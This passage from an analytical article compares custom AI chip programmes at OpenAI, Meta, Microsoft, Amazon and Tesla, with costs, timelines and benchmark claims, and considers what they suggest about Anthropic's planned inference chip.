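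Blackwell will also be an old chip by the time Jalapeño reaches large volumes in late 2027. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses HBM4, the same new type of memory as Jalapeño, and customers were already receiving Rubin chips in August. Nvidia finished Rubin's design only a month before OpenAI finished Jalapeño's, so Nvidia's experience in getting chips into production has given it a lead of many months.

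Jalapeño did more work per megawatt than Rubin but produced about the same number of tokens per dollar, based on early Rubin results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July. At that rate, OpenAI would save nothing by using its own chip. However, Rubin was using speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, and Jalapeño was not yet doing so. Shan and colleagues estimate that this technique cuts the cost of a token by a factor of three to five. OpenAI could therefore move well ahead on cost, but Rubin could also improve because Nvidia's software for it was still at an early stage.

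OpenAI has already had to revise the chip. The results came from its first version, and by August TSMC was making a second version that should do about 25% more work per watt.

### How specialised is it?

Tan concluded that a chip designed around a company's own language models will beat any GPU. Shan and colleagues disagree that Jalapeño is that specialised and call it a general inference chip. The public results support their view, because none of the three models was part of OpenAI's original production plan. OpenAI says the chip's advantage is larger on its own most advanced models, but it published no figures for them.

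OpenAI also chose to run prefill and decode on the same chips. The balance between the two changes during the day and has changed between model generations, so dedicating separate chips to each would leave some idle while requests waited for others. OpenAI gave up some efficiency for this flexibility. Anthropic would lose that flexibility if its first chip did only decode, although its suppliers' chips could absorb some of the changes in demand.

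The gains seem to come from the memory and the connections inside the chip. Jalapeño reads 15.4 terabytes a second from memory, and each group of processor cores has quick access to its own portion. Software therefore has to put the weights and the cache in the right places. With help from AI, OpenAI's programmers more than doubled the output at some settings in less than two weeks.

### Meta

Meta began designing its first AI chip in 2020, and its record is more mixed. Reuters reported that Meta dropped an inference chip after it did badly in a small trial, then ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in 2022. Meta had more success with the narrower job of recommendation, or choosing the posts and advertisements each user sees. By 2024 the second version of its accelerator, MTIA, was doing this work in its data centres. Meta reported that it was three times as fast as the first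 version on four important models, but that comparison does not show whether it was better than a GPU.

Training chips have been harder to develop. Meta began testing one in 2025, but in February 2026 the press reported that Meta had abandoned its most advanced training design because of technical difficulties and turned to a simpler one.

Meta planned to start producing its next chip, Iris, in September 2026. Broadcom expected to begin production shipments of an MTIA chip for inference and recommendation in the quarter from August to October, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. The timing suggests this chip is Iris, although Broadcom did not use the name. Broadcom plans to deliver three generations of MTIA by the end of 2027 and expects Meta to deploy 3 gigawatts of them through 2028. Meta's first order for a full gigawatt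 starts arriving in the second half of 2027, about seven years after Meta began designing its first chip.

### Microsoft

Microsoft reportedly started work on its Maia chips in 2019 and unveiled the first, Maia 100, in November 2023. The next one slipped by at least six months. Press reports in June 2025 blamed late design changes, a shortage of engineers and the departure of many from the team. Microsoft introduced the chip as Maia 200 in January 2026 and said it delivered 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware it was already using. Microsoft has not disclosed how many of the chips it has installed.

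Shan and colleagues describe the Meta and Microsoft programmes as "not getting off the ground" despite their long history. That is too harsh, since both companies have chips in their data centres, but neither is known to have replaced a large part of its GPU purchases. Microsoft, which started its own programme seven years earlier, is also expected to buy 40% of the Jalapeño chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*.

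### Amazon

Amazon bought an experienced team, the Israeli chip designer Annapurna Labs, in 2015. It offered customers its first inference chip, Inferentia, in 2019 and its first training chip, Trainium, in 2022. TSMC makes the chips, and partners such as Marvell have helped with the design.

Trainium reached a very large scale only with its second generation, which Amazon put on general sale in December 2024. Amazon said the chip gave 30% to 40% better performance for the price than the GPU servers then available. By October 2025 the company had installed nearly half a million of them in a project for Anthropic. Amazon needed about ten years and a very large outside customer to reach that scale. Anthropic already has enough work of its own to fill that many chips, which should make it easier to get there in less time.

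### Tesla

In August 2021, Tesla announced Dojo, a system designed to train driving software on video from its cars, using a chip manufactured by TSMC. Tesla began producing the system in July 2023. Two years later, Elon Musk disbanded the team. He said that Tesla should not split its engineers between two very different chip designs, and that the chips it was developing for its cars could also handle training reasonably well. Bloomberg reported that about 20 team members had already left for a start-up.

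By this account, Dojo failed because another design could do most of its job. Musk had a reason to prefer that explanation to one of technical failure, and Tesla never published enough results for outsiders to judge the hardware. In January 2026, Musk said Tesla would resume work on a later version.

### What the successes have in common

The table compares the five programmes. The figures for scale and performance come from the companies or their partners.

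| Programme | Work began | Design partner and foundry | First use | Purpose | Scale | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | 2024 | Broadcom, TSMC | Planned for end of 2026 | Inference | 1.3 GW planned for 2027 | 1.5 to 1.9 times Blackwell's work per watt |
| Meta's MTIA | 2020 | Broadcom for current chips, TSMC | By 2024 | Recommendation, now also other inference | 3 GW planned through 2028 | Second version three times as fast as the first |
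| Microsoft's Maia | 2019, reportedly | Partner not confirmed, TSMC | 2024 | Mainly inference | Not published | 30% more performance per dollar than its other new hardware |
| Amazon's Trainium | Team acquired in 2015 | Marvell and others, TSMC | 2022 | Training and inference | Nearly 500,000 second-generation chips for Anthropic by October 2025 | 30% to 40% better performance for the price than GPU servers |
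| Tesla's Dojo | By 2021 | None named, TSMC | 2023 | Training on video | Small, closed in 2025 | No detailed comparison |

The kind of work a chip is built for seems to matter more than having a large in-house workload, which all these companies had. Google's first TPU and Meta's MTIA both succeeded at well-understood inference jobs, while Meta's training chip and Dojo ran into trouble. Trainium is the main exception, and it took two generations to succeed. This record favours starting with inference, as OpenAI did.

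Persistence also seems to help. Amazon and Meta reached large orders only after several chips, and Google needed a second TPU before it could train models. Shan and colleagues say first-generation chips are generally not competitive, though they treat Jalapeño as an exception. OpenAI started on later chips before seeing how its first one performs in service. Its second was approaching tape-out in September, and Broadcom was already working with it on a third. Each design costs roughly half a billion dollars, so a company that wants several generations has to commit well over a billion before it knows how the first has turned out.

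An experienced partner probably saves time. Broadcom works on chips for Google, OpenAI and Meta, and Tan said it was shipping its version of Google's eighth-generation TPU before MediaTek had shipped its own, even though MediaTek had started earlier. This is weak evidence, because Tan was defending Broadcom's position with its largest customers. (He said Broadcom's version was the inference chip and MediaTek's the training chip, but The Next Web had reported the reverse.) Broadcom's help is also expensive. Its chip division had a gross margin of about 76% in the quarter to August, although the margin on custom chips is below the division's average.

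Software is harder to compare, because companies seldom say how much the code contributed to a disappointing result. OpenAI's quick improvements show how much a new chip's performance can improve after it is made. Anthropic's engineers, who have adapted Claude to four suppliers' accelerators, should be able to do similar work.

No first-generation chip has clearly replaced a large share of its owner's accelerator purchases. Google's TPU came closest, taking over much of the company's inference, but Google kept buying GPUs for training. OpenAI also needs other companies' chips for training. A week before it published the Jalapeño results, it announced a site in Ohio with 8 gigawatts of computing capacity and Nvidia as the only chip supplier, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). The site's capacity is about six times the Jalapeño capacity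 OpenAI plans for 2027.

Six companies, including Google, are too few to give Anthropic's odds as a percentage. The sample also makes success look more common than it is, because companies publish benchmarks when a chip does well, whereas most of what is known about the cancelled chips comes from unnamed sources. Other companies may have given up on a chip without anyone outside finding out.

### Where Anthropic fits

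Anthropic most resembles OpenAI. Both have a huge inference workload, experienced recruits and, if the October reports are right, the same design partner. Anthropic is about two years behind, since OpenAI taped out its first chip in November 2025 and Anthropic probably won't do so before October 2027. By then OpenAI should have its second chip in production or close to it.

The chip described in the October reports would also be less ambitious than Jalapeño. It would use an older type of memory and draw nearly twice as much power, and the reported first run would amount to a fifth of the capacity OpenAI plans for 2027. If these unconfirmed figures are right, the chip would be closer to the early efforts at Meta and Amazon, where each company gained experience from its first chip and used later ones for most of its computing.

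Anthropic can start modestly because it has so much other capacity on the way. Tan expects it to deploy 5 gigawatts of Google's TPU 8i in 2027 and another 10 gigawatts of TPUs in 2028. Those TPUs also set a high standard for Anthropic's own chip, since Tan rates the 8i at least comparable to Nvidia's Rubin. Meta was able to improve its early chips while GPUs ran most of its workloads. Anthropic could rely on TPUs in the same way while it improves its own chip, if it is willing to pay for a second and third generation.
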